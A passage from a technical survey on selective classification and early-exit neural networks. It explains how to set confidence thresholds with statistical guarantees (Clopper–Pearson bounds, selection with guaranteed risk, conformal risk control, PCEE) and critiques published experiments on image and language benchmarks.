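| Raw confidence | 22.34% | 6.60 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.22% | 6.83 |
| Measured averages | 24.54% | 4.62 |
| Clopper–Pearson bounds | 23.26% | 5.33 |

The version with measured averages follows the same procedure but uses the estimates without any margin. It was the fastest but exceeded the limit. The version with bounds stayed a point below the limit and saved 32% of the operations. The thresholds on raw and temperature-scaled confidence were chosen as if calibration were perfect. They hardly changed the error, but saved only 16% and 13% of the operations.

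The overshoot of 0.22 points is weak evidence on its own, because an error rate near 24% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.43 points. More generally, a procedure that uses measured averages and is set to meet the limit exactly will exceed it about half the time, and more often if it searches for the lowest threshold that seems to qualify.

That search also leaves a gap in the proof for the version with bounds. The proof applies the bounds as if γ were fixed, but the program tries many values of γ on the same 20,000 images and keeps the lowest that passes, which may have passed by chance. The effect is probably small, since neighbouring thresholds share almost all their images. A program could close the gap by lowering γ from 1 in steps fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure, as with bins tested from the top.

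A valid bound on the total rise limits only an average, so the error rate can still be high among the few images that leave with a confidence just above γ.

### When the binomial calculation no longer applies

The smoothing in PCEE-WS breaks the argument in two ways. It uses outcomes from other bins, so the smoothed accuracy no longer estimates the accuracy of one bin alone. The smoothed values are also not independent, because neighbouring examples share most of their neighbours. A bin with four examples therefore can't be treated as having either four or 600 independent outcomes.

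Treating the smoothed accuracy as a count can therefore give a false bound. In the earlier example, accuracy jumped from 70% to 90%, and smoothing gave the bin just below the jump an accuracy of 78%. Suppose the engineer collects ten times as many examples and averages over 1,500 neighbours. The bias stays the same, but the interval around the biased value narrows. If the engineer treats the result as 1,170 correct out of 1,500, the lower bound is about 75%, five points above the true accuracy.

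An engineer can still use smoothing to choose the bin edges, as long as the bounds come from raw counts in a separate part of the held-out set.

Repeated checking causes a different problem. If an engineer labels examples in batches and stops as soon as a bin passes, the bin has many chances to pass by luck. Gupta and colleagues proved a bound that holds at every sample size at once, so the engineer can stop at any time. Its margin is much wider, at roughly 22 points for the top bin of the five-bin example and 5 points if that bin had 3,000 examples. Deciding the number of labels beforehand allows a much narrower margin.

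Binomial bounds are too optimistic when examples are dependent. Suppose the 250 examples in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 are five near-identical copies of each of 50 photographs. The bin then has only 50 independent examples, 41 of them classified correctly, and the lower bound falls from 0.76 to 0.66.

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* addresses this problem for networks that label every pixel of an image. Its bound widens as one pixel's label more strongly influences the labels of others. In tests on nine datasets, a bound that treated pixels as independent was smaller than the bins' actual errors, while the new bound was consistent with the measured errors. Fifty calibration images were enough for useful margins because each contains many pixels. However, the strength of the influence has to be estimated with a second fitted model, so the guarantee is itself an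 estimate.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel relax the independence assumption in another way, requiring only that the examples be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Their intervals work with isotonic blocks as well as fixed bins. But each interval applies to one new prediction at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that every accepted row of a table meets the target.

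## A threshold for the average accuracy of all accepted predictions

A user who needs an accuracy of t only on average doesn't need every bin to reach it. The program instead measures the overall accuracy of all held-out predictions above a confidence cut-off, and uses the lowest cut-off at which this accuracy is at least t. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) call this the bounded-improvement problem in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*.

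### Pooling everything above a cut-off

In the five-bin example with t = 0.80, the lowest cut-off that passes is 0.6, with 722 correct answers out of 900, or 80.2%.

The estimated accuracy is 0.2 percentage points above the 80% target, but its standard error is 1.3 points. If the true accuracy were 79%, a sample of 900 would still show 80% or more about a quarter of the time. Searching for a cut-off adds to the problem, because the lowest one that seems to pass often does so by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using 200 held-out examples and a 5% limit on errors. Cut-offs chosen from the estimate alone broke the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Cut-offs chosen with Clopper–Pearson bounds never broke it, but with so few examples they accepted less than 1% of predictions.

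The five-bin example has enough data for the bounds to be useful. With five candidate cut-offs and an overall α of 0.05, each bound gets a failure probability of 0.01. The lower bounds on accuracy are 0.90 for a cut-off of 0.9, 0.85 for 0.8, 0.805 for 0.7, 0.77 for 0.6 and 0.74 for 0.5. The program therefore uses 0.7 and accepts 750 predictions. The groups of predictions accepted at each cut-off overlap, but adding up the failure probabilities is valid however strongly the bounds depend on each other.

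Here are the pooled rules beside the rules that require 80% in every bin:

| Rule at t = 0.80 | Cut-off | Accepted | Correct | Accuracy | Weakest accepted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, from the estimate | 0.6 | 900 | 722 | 80.2% | 62% |
| Average, from the lower bound | 0.7 | 750 | 629 | 83.9% | 71% |
| Every bin, from the estimates | 0.8 | 550 | 487 | 88.5% | 82% |
| Every bin, from the lower bounds | 0.9 | 300 | 282 | 94.0% | 94% |

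With lower bounds, pooling raises coverage from 30% to 75%. Part of the gain comes from letting more accurate bins offset less accurate ones. The rest comes from the larger sample, which brings the bound closer to the estimate. The bound is 3.4 points below the estimate for the 750 pooled predictions, and about six points below for the 250 predictions in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9.

### What the larger coverage costs

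The 200 least confident predictions accepted using the pooled lower bound are right only 71% of the time, and their accuracy could be much lower. The two bins above them have 487 correct answers out of 550, so the pooled estimate would still have been 80% if this third bin had only 113 correct out of 200, or 56.5%.

Some kinds of input can also exceed the error limit even when the average over all accepted predictions meets it. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images with one pooled threshold and a 20% limit on errors. Among accepted images, the error rate was 0–2% for two image generators and 23–30% for two others.

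Unlike the floor for every bin, the average also depends on how many predictions fall in each bin. At a cut-off of 0.7, the three accepted bins hold 200, 250 and 300 predictions, from the least to the most confident. If new cases arrived in the proportions 400, 250 and 100, the average accuracy would be 77.7%, even if the accuracy of each bin stayed the same.

A guarantee on average accuracy is enough when only the total number of errors matters. This was true of the botanists' fruiting dates, and it is true of labelling a large data set for later training, as in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025). An average is not enough when each error affects a particular person or triggers a particular action. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, warn that a system that is safe on average may be unsafe for one software tool, one category of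 banned content or one subgroup of patients.

They also calculated how many labelled examples separate guarantees need. With a 90% target, a true accuracy of 95% and an overall failure probability of 0.05, a single group needs 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of passing. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If the true accuracy is 91% instead, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Dividing the failure probability among groups requires fairly few extra examples per group, but proving that a group meets a target it barely exceeds requires very many. Bins in a confidence-to-accuracy table where accuracy crosses t have this second difficulty.

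A user can also ask for both guarantees at different levels, such as 80% on average and at least 60% in every bin. In the five-bin example, the engineer could split α = 0.05 equally between the pooled bounds and the bin bounds. At a cut-off of 0.7, the lower bound is then 0.801 for the average and 0.62 for the weakest bin, so both guarantees hold together with probability at least 95%. The program still accepts 750 predictions.

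### Selection with guaranteed risk

An early method of this kind for deep networks is *selection with guaranteed risk* (SGR), which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. "Risk" here means the error rate among accepted predictions. Instead of a few preset cut-offs, SGR can use the confidence of any held-out example, and it finds one by binary search:

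1. Sort the n held-out examples by confidence and place the cut-off at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the examples at or above the cut-off, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. If the bound is below the limit, move the cut-off halfway down the remaining range. Otherwise, move it halfway up.
4. After $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, return the last cut-off and its bound.

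Each round applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to errors instead of correct answers, with a failure probability of $\alpha/\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ to correct for testing repeatedly. With 25,000 examples there are 15 rounds, so the failure probability in each is $\alpha/15$. Testing every possible cut-off would require dividing $\alpha$ by 25,000.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied SGR to ImageNet with α = 0.001, using about 25,000 images to choose the cut-off and another 25,000 for testing. Their headline result was for ResNet-50 and used *top-5* error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the true label is not among the network's five highest-scoring ones. With a guaranteed limit of 2% on this error, the network accepted 59.4% of the test images and had an error of 1.9% on them. For the single predicted label, coverage was 25.9% with a 2% limit and 48.8% with a 5% limit.

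The published proof is a sketch, and it has the same gap as Park and colleagues' search for an exit threshold, because SGR uses the outcomes already seen to choose its next cut-off. None of the test errors in the paper exceeded its bound, so the practical effect may be small. SGR is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

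Later methods avoid the gap by fixing the candidates or their order in advance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each cut-off as a hypothesis to test. One option is to divide α among all the candidates, as in the five-bin example, but a finer grid then makes each test stricter. With 50 candidates, each would get 0.001, and the cut-off of 0.7 would no longer pass.

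The other option is to test the cut-offs from strictest to loosest, using the full α for each, as with bins tested from the top. For the five candidates, this doesn't change the result, because the bound at 0.6 rises only from 0.77 to 0.78. With 50 candidates, the cut-off of 0.7 can still pass if all the stricter ones do. A very strict cut-off may accept too few examples to pass, which would end the test at once. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out cut-offs that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images.

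An engineer can also split the held-out set, choose a cut-off on one part and test only that cut-off on the other. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares this with dividing α. The paper uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to decide which of a language model's answers to maths problems to accept. The rule had three thresholds with 125 possible combinations, and the limit on errors was 15%.

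When α = 0.05 was divided by 125, giving 0.0004, no combination passed in any of 20 random splits of the data. With a single test on separate data, the chosen combination passed in 12 of the 20. The difference is due to sample size, because a rule needs at least 49 accepted problems without an error to pass at a failure probability of 0.0004, compared with 19 at 0.05. The method accepted about 21% of problems, or only about 32 of the 151 in the calibration set.

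### When a higher cut-off raises the error

All these methods bound the error at particular cut-offs, so they remain valid even if the error rises and falls as the cut-off increases. The error can rise because a higher cut-off removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. In the earlier example, where the top bin split into halves with accuracies of 98% and 90%, raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the error from 6% to 10%. Even where true accuracy rises steadily, the measured error rises and falls. If 282 of 300 accepted examples are correct, rejecting one of the correct ones raises the error from 6.00% to 6.02%.

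This is an obstacle for *conformal risk control*, a general method for keeping the expected loss on a new example below a limit. To apply it here, one first has to write the accuracy target as an average loss, as *LEC* (2025) does. For a given cut-off, let example i have the loss

$$L_i = \begin{cases} t & \text{if accepted and wrong,} \\ -(1-t) & \text{if accepted and right,} \\ 0 & \text{if rejected.} \end{cases}$$

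The average loss is zero or less exactly when the accuracy of the accepted predictions is at least t. With t = 0.80, each error adds 0.8 to the total loss and each correct answer subtracts 0.2. A cut-off of 0.6 accepts 178 errors and 722 correct answers, so the total is 178 × 0.8 − 722 × 0.2 = −2 and the cut-off passes. A cut-off of 0.5 fails because its total is +26.

The original proof for conformal risk control starts by hypothetically adding the new example to the n held-out ones. If all n + 1 are exchangeable, the new example is equally likely to be any one of them. The program chooses its cut-off using the n held-out examples and the largest loss the new one could have. This cut-off is at least as strict as one chosen using all n + 1 examples. If a stricter cut-off never increases any example's loss, the expected loss stays within the limit.

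That condition fails for this loss. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) explains that rejecting a wrong answer lowers its loss to zero, while rejecting a right one raises it to zero. So the standard theorem doesn't apply, although the proof in *LEC* relies on the same kind of argument.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the condition with *stability*, meaning that leaving out one example changes the result very little. Let $\hat{c}$ be the cut-off chosen from all n + 1 examples and $\hat{c}_{-i}$ the one chosen without example i. The procedure is β-stable if

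$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\hat{c}_{-i})\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\hat{c})\right] + \beta.$$

Because the examples are exchangeable, the left side equals the expected loss on a new example. The program chose $\hat{c}$ so that the first term on the right is at most zero. The expected loss on a new example is therefore at most β, and the program can lower this bound to zero by requiring an average of at most −β instead of at most zero.

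For accepted-set accuracy, Angelopoulos proves that

$$\beta = \frac{2\max(t,\,1-t)\;\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the cut-off moves when one example is left out. Only examples that the moving cut-off passes change their loss, each by at most max(t, 1 − t), and there are at most K of them on either side. With 1,000 examples, t = 0.90 and a K of 10, β is 0.018.

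K tends to be small when the confidence ranks answers well, because the error then crosses the limit quickly and only once. If the error stays close to the limit over a long stretch of the ranking, leaving out one example can move the cut-off from one end of the stretch to the other.

In practice, the engineer has to estimate β by resampling the held-out set, and no proof yet covers that step. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 held-out images and a 90% target, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test was clearly more conservative, and its coverage varied more between samples.

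The loss is an average over all predictions, including rejected ones, so an excess of β lowers the accuracy of the accepted set by β divided by the coverage. An excess of 0.006 lowers accuracy by one percentage point at 60% coverage and by six points at 10%. The paper's corollary on accuracy appears to leave out this division.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds the excess without an estimate of stability. If the program chooses from $m$ fixed cut-offs, and the strictest one meets the limit, the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For 100 cut-offs, the paper's formula gives a bound of 0.056 with 1,000 examples and 0.018 with 10,000.

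They also prove that no better rate is possible for this rule in general, and a known counterexample shows why. Suppose that every cut-off except the strictest has a true loss of 0.3, the limit is 0.2, and the measured losses at different cut-offs are independent. With 100 examples, each bad cut-off has a slightly less than 1% chance of looking acceptable. If there are 100 bad cut-offs, the expected loss of the chosen cut-off is 0.18, which is within the limit. With 200, at least one usually looks acceptable, and the expected loss rises to 0.25. The risk is smaller with real cut-offs because neighbouring ones accept almost the same examples, so adding more creates far fewer separate chances for a bad one to look acceptable.

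### One held-out set or the average over many

Conformal risk control promises something different from a Clopper–Pearson bound. Let $A_D$ be the true accuracy of the accepted set when the program chooses its cut-off from the held-out set D, and let $\varphi_D$ be the coverage. SGR and Learn then Test aim for

$$\Pr_D\,(A_D \ge t) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

At least a share 1 − α of all possible held-out sets must lead to a cut-off that meets the target. (A set for which the program accepts nothing counts as meeting it.) Conformal risk control aims for

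$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[\varphi_D A_D]}{\mathbb{E}_D[\varphi_D]} \ge t.$$

The average accuracy is the share of correct predictions among all accepted predictions, pooled over all possible held-out sets. Held-out sets that lead to a low cut-off count for more because more predictions pass it.

Neither promise implies the other. If half of all held-out sets give an accuracy of 85% and half give 75%, with equal coverage, the average meets a target of 80%, but half of the engineers miss it. If 95% of the sets give exactly 80% and the rest give 40%, the first promise holds with α = 0.05, but the average is only 78%.

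Lin and Dong compared rules of both kinds on language models that answered questions or abstained, with a 15% limit on errors. These are the results over 100 random splits for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions:

| Rule | Average error | Questions answered | Splits above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 17.0% | 62.0% | 72% |
| *LEC* | 14.6% | 58.7% | 20% |
| Lin and Dong's rule | 13.9% | 55.3% | 9% |
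| Clopper–Pearson bound | 11.9% | 47.8% | 2% |

Lin and Dong's rule uses the same loss as *LEC* but also requires every stricter cut-off to pass, so one cut-off passing by chance isn't enough. They prove only that its average error meets the limit as the number of held-out examples approaches infinity. Both rules kept the average error below 15% and answered more questions than the Clopper–Pearson rule, but the error exceeded the limit in one split in five with *LEC* and one in eleven with Lin and Dong's rule.

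A hospital that calibrates one classifier on one held-out set needs the guarantee that holds with probability 1 − α, because good average accuracy over sets it never collected doesn't help its patients. For a company that recalibrates every week on fresh examples, good weeks can make up for bad ones, so it can use the rule that guarantees accuracy only on average over held-out sets, which lets it accept more predictions.

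## One accuracy threshold across the exits of a network

An early-exit network can make a prediction at several depths, so the program may have to decide several times per input whether to accept one. Mofakhami and colleagues designed PCEE for this setting. When the program rejects a prediction, the network keeps computing and makes a new one at the next exit, instead of the input going to a person.

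### The inference loop

The engineer makes a confidence-to-accuracy table for each exit, and the user chooses one accuracy target t for all of them. For each new input, the program follows these steps:

1. Run the network up to the next exit and compute the label and its raw confidence.
2. Look up the accuracy of the matching bin in that exit's table.
3. If the bin accuracy is at least t, return the label and stop.
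4. Otherwise, go back to step 1. At the last exit, return the label without a lookup.

Suppose a network has three exits and an accuracy target of 0.80. At exit 1, an image gets a confidence of 0.87, but the accuracy for that confidence bin is 0.74, so the network continues. At exit 2, the confidence is 0.91 and the bin accuracy is 0.83, so the program returns that label without running the rest of the network. A raw confidence cut-off of 0.85 would have stopped the image at exit 1.

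Each exit is a single extra layer followed by a softmax, and all the exits are trained together with the main network. This could make the last layer less accurate, but the effect was small. With the intermediate exits, the large MSDNet's final accuracy fell from 94.23% to 93.86% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 74.71% to 74.85% on CIFAR-100.

Mofakhami and colleagues measured how accuracy and calibration error change with depth in the large MSDNet on CIFAR-100:

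| Exit | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 0.062 |
| 2 | 66.6% | 0.083 |
| 3 | 69.2% | 0.089 |
| 4 | 71.7% | 0.091 |
| 5 | 73.0% | 0.107 |
| 6 | 74.2% | 0.102 |
| 7 | 74.7% | 0.119 |
| 8 | 74.9% | 0.139 |

The network is mostly overconfident, and more so at the deeper exits. If every bin is overconfident, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Under that assumption, average confidence rises from about 71% at exit 1 to 89% at exit 8, while accuracy rises by only ten points. A raw confidence cut-off that suits exit 1 is therefore too lenient at exit 7.

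Calibration error rises even more steeply in a 12-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, from 0.051 at the first exit to 0.299 at the last. Overconfidence alone can't explain the 0.299. The last exit's accuracy was 79.25%, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so average confidence can be at most 20.75 points too high. Either some bins were strongly underconfident, or the accuracy and calibration error come from different data.

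One remedy is to set a separate raw cut-off for each exit, but the engineer has to search for good values. Mofakhami and colleagues calculate that ten candidate values between 0.81 and 0.90 at each of eight exits give 10⁸ combinations, and the engineer has to repeat the search whenever the user wants a different accuracy. The last exit always answers, so it needs no cut-off and 10⁷ combinations would be enough. The engineer could also compute all the confidences once and reuse them for every combination. Even so, each additional exit makes the search ten times larger, while PCEE needs only one more table.

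PCEE avoids the search by considering one combination of cut-offs for each t. If accuracy rises with confidence at every exit, the tables convert t into one raw cut-off per exit, and all these cut-offs correspond to the same accuracy. This combination doesn't necessarily give the best accuracy for a given amount of computation. The experiments don't show whether it does, because every method, including raw confidence, used the same threshold at all exits.

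### The image-classification experiments

The main experiments used MSDNets with four, six or eight layers on the CIFAR datasets and five layers on ImageNet. They used the held-out images both to fill PCEE's tables and to tune the competing methods. The CIFAR-100 results are averages over three training runs.

With a threshold of 0.73 on CIFAR-100, the large network reached 73.97% accuracy with PCEE-WS, the smoothed version, and 72.72% with raw confidence. It used an average of 3.02 of its eight layers with PCEE-WS and 2.43 with raw confidence. Mofakhami and colleagues count the 72.72% as a failure to meet the target. But the shortfall of 0.28 points is smaller than the standard deviation of PCEE-WS's accuracy between training runs, which was 0.46 points.

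The additional layers account for most of the difference. At two lower targets, PCEE-WS reached 72.97% with 2.62 layers and 73.48% with 2.82, so the extra 0.2 layers added about half a point. At that rate, it would reach 72.5% with 2.43 layers, slightly less than raw confidence achieved.

CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. Both rules exceeded every target there, and these are the results for the large network:

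| Rule | Threshold | Accuracy | Average layers | Operations per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.75 | 91.69% | 1.18 | 9.2 |
| PCEE | 0.75 | 92.31% | 1.34 | 11.9 |
| Raw confidence | 0.85 | 92.55% | 1.32 | 11.7 |
| PCEE | 0.85 | 93.11% | 1.57 | 17.0 |
| Raw confidence | 0.93 | 93.20% | 1.54 | 16.4 |
| PCEE | 0.93 | 93.75% | 1.95 | 25.3 |

At the same threshold, PCEE is always more accurate than raw confidence, but when the two use similar amounts of computation, raw confidence is slightly more accurate. Raw confidence with a cut-off of 0.85 is more accurate than PCEE at 0.75, and with a cut-off of 0.93 it is more accurate than PCEE at 0.85, in both cases with slightly fewer operations. PCEE therefore changes which point a given threshold selects on roughly the same curve of accuracy against computation, without making the network more efficient.

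On ImageNet, the order of the two rules was reversed. At a threshold of 0.74, raw confidence reached 75.08% accuracy with 2.82 layers and PCEE reached 74.39% with 2.56, so both met the target. This happens when a network is underconfident near the threshold, because the table then accepts predictions that a raw cut-off would reject. The two rules again had the same trade-off between accuracy and layers used. PCEE's best result, 75.25% with 3.03 layers, lies exactly on a straight line between two of the results for raw confidence.

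The pretrained vision transformer gave a stronger test. On ImageNet, its early layers were underconfident, and it became overconfident only after layer 9 of 12. PCEE still met its accuracy targets. Exiting on raw confidence gave higher accuracy but used more layers, and the two methods' curves of accuracy against computation hardly differed. PCEE's advantage was that a user could ask for a low accuracy and get a fast answer, whereas cut-offs on raw confidence kept the network running longer than necessary.

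Temperature scaling does nearly the same job as the tables, with one fitted temperature per exit instead of 50 bin accuracies. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches would perform similarly on a perfectly calibrated network. Their other calibrated baseline, the Laplace approximation, could probably have performed better, since they ran it with default settings and a single random sample per prediction. With it, the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.09% to 87.40% as the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.92.

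The paper's title refers to another result, about early exits in general. A large network that stops early can be more accurate than a small network that always runs to the end. Using no more computation than the full small MSDNet, the large MSDNet with PCEE reached 93.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.04% for the small one. The corresponding figures were 73.06% and 71.24% on CIFAR-100, and 72.13% and 70.7% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the large network had this advantage with every exit rule tested.

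Stopping early can improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the small network with PCEE-WS reached 71.81% using about half its layers, while the oracle, which always returns the last layer's label, reached 71.64%. Some images get the right label at an early exit and a wrong one at the end, an effect known as *overthinking*.

### Why the target is not a floor for the whole network

For a single classifier with exact bin accuracies, the lookup rule guarantees at least the desired accuracy. With several exits, this guarantee can fail even if every number in every table is exact, although Mofakhami and colleagues write that accuracy thresholds find the earliest exit that "guarantees at least the desired accuracy".

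The last exit accepts every input that reaches it. No earlier exit met the target on these inputs, so they are usually the hardest. Overall accuracy can therefore fall below t. When t is 0.80, for example, overall accuracy is 71% if 60% of images leave early with 85% accuracy and the last exit is right on half of the rest. The method also can't achieve a target far above the full network's accuracy. The large MSDNet is right on 74.9% of CIFAR-100 images, so setting t to 0.80 can't produce 80% overall. The published plots therefore stop at the full network's accuracy.

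*SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) sets a separate threshold at each exit to limit the error rate among the predictions accepted there. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with a 5% limit had a measured error of 4.8%, compared with 7.5% for a common rule based on the entropy of the softmax outputs. But the network's overall error was 17.7% (82.3% accuracy), so the limit evidently covers only the images that leave early.

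To fix this, the program can also look up the bin's accuracy at the last exit and reject the prediction if that accuracy is below the threshold. Coverage then drops below 100%, and someone has to deal with the rejected inputs.

#### Examples that never reach an exit

The tables can also misstate an exit's accuracy on the examples it actually answers. Mofakhami and colleagues write that each layer's reliability diagram is "constructed from the validation dataset". Their algorithm takes the finished diagrams as input, and they describe no step that removes examples an earlier exit would have answered. This implies that every table uses all the held-out examples, though the paper doesn't discuss the point. The table for exit 2 then gives that exit's accuracy on all inputs in a bin, although exit 2 only answers the ones that exit 1 passes on.

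Suppose a bin at exit 2 has 200 held-out examples and exit 2 labels 160 of them correctly, which just meets a target of 80%. Exit 1 would have stopped 120 of the 200 and labeled 96 of those correctly, which also just meets the target. On the 80 that remain, exit 2 is right 50 times, or 62.5%. The network then gets 96 + 50 = 146 of the 200 right, or 73%, although both tables show 80%.

The missing correct answers are ones that exit 2 would have given but never gets to give. It would have been right on 110 of the 120 examples that leave at exit 1. In general, let s be the share of a bin's examples that leave earlier, $a_{\text{left}}$ the exit's accuracy on those, and $a_{\text{reach}}$ its accuracy on the ones that reach it. The table shows

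$$a = s\,a_{\text{left}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{reach}},$$

so it overstates the accuracy that matters by

$$a - a_{\text{reach}} = s\,(a_{\text{left}} - a_{\text{reach}}).$$

In the example, the error is 0.6 × (0.917 − 0.625), or 17.5 percentage points. It disappears if examples with the same confidence at exit 2 are equally easy whether or not exit 1 would have stopped them, but that is unlikely, because a confident prediction at exit 1 is additional evidence that an image is easy.

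Collecting more examples doesn't fix the problem. With 20,000 examples in the bin and 16,000 correct, a Clopper–Pearson bound with a failure probability of 0.01 would be about 79%, still far above 62.5%. The problem can also exist when overall accuracy is good, because accuracy above the threshold at exit 1 can offset accuracy below it at exit 2. Mofakhami and colleagues report accuracy only over whole test sets.

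Aperstein and Apartsin (2025) describe the same effect in *CalexNet* for exits added to an already trained network. They set a threshold for each class and exit so that the *precision*, the share of predictions of that class that are correct, stays close to the full network's. They point out that using the full validation set makes precision at later exits look too high, because the set includes easy examples that would have left earlier, so they calibrate each exit only on the examples that reach it. This supports the argument but gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice, since they attribute most of their method's improvement to a change in how the exits are trained.

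#### Rebuilding the tables

The same repair works for PCEE. The engineer fills the table for exit 1 with all the held-out examples, removes the ones that exit 1 accepts at the target t, fills the table for exit 2 with the rest, and does the same for each later exit. In the example, the bin at exit 2 then holds 80 examples with an accuracy of 62.5%, so the program sends inputs that fall in this bin on to exit 3.

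If the bin accuracies are exact and the last exit uses a lookup, the accuracy floor of t holds for the whole network, as it does for a single classifier, because every accepted bin has an accuracy of at least t on the inputs that reach it.

The user can no longer change the target t and keep the same tables, because a stricter t stops fewer examples at exit 1 and a different mix reaches exit 2. The engineer has to recount the bins for each new t, but can do so from the stored confidences and outcomes without running the network again. Aperstein and Apartsin similarly train their exits once and repeat only the calibration for each of eight settings.

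The other drawback is that each later exit has a smaller sample. For CIFAR-100, Aperstein and Apartsin had about 100 validation images per class before exit 1 and fewer than 30 after it. They considered this too few, so they merged the 100 classes into 20 broader ones, which raised the counts per class to about 500 before exit 1 and 200 to 300 after it.

Bounding the accuracy of every bin at every exit requires many examples per bin. With seven exits of 50 bins each and an overall failure probability of 0.05, each of the 350 bounds is allowed a failure probability of 0.00014. If every example in a bin is correct, the lower bound on its accuracy is 91.5% with 100 examples and only 80.1% with 40. The calculation is also no longer strictly valid for the later exits, because outcomes at exit 1 affect which examples fill the next exit's table.

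Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, found a related failure in a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Each exit's set misses the true label with probability 10%, but these errors can add up if the program stops at the first exit whose set contains only one label. With four exits that fail on different inputs, up to 40% of the answers can be wrong. In tests on eight combinations of language task and network, the returned sets contained the true label only 81.4% of the time, against a target of 90%.

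Their remedy gives each candidate label the worst score it has received at any exit so far, and removes the label once this score passes a cut-off. The cut-off is set from the worst scores of the true labels across all exits. A label that survives to the last exit must also be in every earlier set, so stopping early can't lose it. This raised the figure to 90.1%, but increased the running time from 51% to 71% of a full pass. The calibration stays valid when the user changes the stopping rule, whereas PCEE's tables have to be rebuilt. But the program may return several labels, and the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs.

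### Whether a later exit would do better

A table of exact accuracies shows how likely the current answer is to be right, but not whether more computation would help. Kubaty and colleagues argue that this makes calibration the wrong goal for exits. Their main example is an image that no exit can classify correctly. Calibrated exits give it low confidence, so the image passes through the entire network and is still misclassified.

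The ideal rule, for someone who knows the true label, is to stop at exit m if

$$\hat{y}_m = y \quad\text{or}\quad \hat{y}_e \ne y \ \text{ for every exit } e \ge m.$$

The program should stop when the current label is right or when no later exit will get it right. For example, accuracy at exit 1 might be 70% both for blurred but recognisable animals and for photographs with ambiguous labels. If later exits reach 95% on the animals but stay at 70% on the ambiguous photographs, the additional computation is worthwhile only for the animals. With a target of 80%, PCEE sends both groups to later exits.

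In the strictest sense, an exit is perfectly calibrated if it gives the true probability of every label for each individual input. Kubaty and colleagues also prove that if every exit did this, all exits would give identical outputs, and those after the first would be useless. Ordinary calibration averages over all inputs with the same confidence, so it doesn't show which inputs the later exits will improve.

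Their alternative is a small network at each exit that estimates the probability that stopping is ideal. It learns from held-out examples for which the labels at all exits are known, and it uses the probabilities of the five leading classes at the current exit and at earlier ones. It adds about 0.001% to the computation. These are the results for an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, with accuracy at three computing budgets and the ECE averaged over the exits:

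| Exit score | 25% of full computation | 50% | 75% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 71.38% | 75.01% | 75.48% | 0.21 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.92% | 75.30% | 75.46% | 0.02 |
| Stopping predictor | 73.27% | 75.66% | 75.58% | 0.15 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but raised accuracy by only half a point at the lowest computation budget. The stopping predictor raised it by almost two points, with much worse calibration. At 75% of the computation, the differences almost disappeared. In two ImageNet experiments with other networks, temperature scaling slightly lowered accuracy at the 25% budget.

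Much of the stopping predictor's gain seems to come from using more than the leading class's probability. With a ResNet-34 on another image benchmark, accuracy at the lowest budget was 48.91% with temperature scaling and 50.67% with the stopping predictor. It fell to 48.81% when the predictor used only the leading class's probabilities. A confidence-to-accuracy table also uses only the leading class, so changing what it estimates might not help much.

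Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately miscalibrated a network. After fitting the temperatures on CIFAR-100, they multiplied them all by 0.3, which made the exits strongly overconfident but improved the trade-off between accuracy and computation. With two classes, the trade-off would have stayed the same, because adjusting the thresholds would give the same exit decisions as before. With 100 classes, the change also affects which images rank highest in confidence, since a low temperature gives more weight to the gap between the two leading classes. The experiment shows that a low ECE doesn't imply good exit decisions, but it doesn't show that overconfidence itself is useful.

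How much this matters depends on what happens to doubtful cases. If the network has to answer every input, stopping early on an image it would get wrong anyway saves computation without reducing accuracy. But in a clinic that refers uncertain scans to a doctor, a rule that returns answers predicted to be wrong would be harmful. The stopping predictor also doesn't provide an accuracy figure to compare with t.

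### Limiting the error of the whole procedure

The network, its exits and the threshold together form one classifier, so an engineer can get a guarantee on overall accuracy without proving anything about single exits. The engineer can run each held-out example through the actual loop and record only the label it outputs. Each exit then receives the same kind of examples it would receive in use, and errors at the last exit also count.

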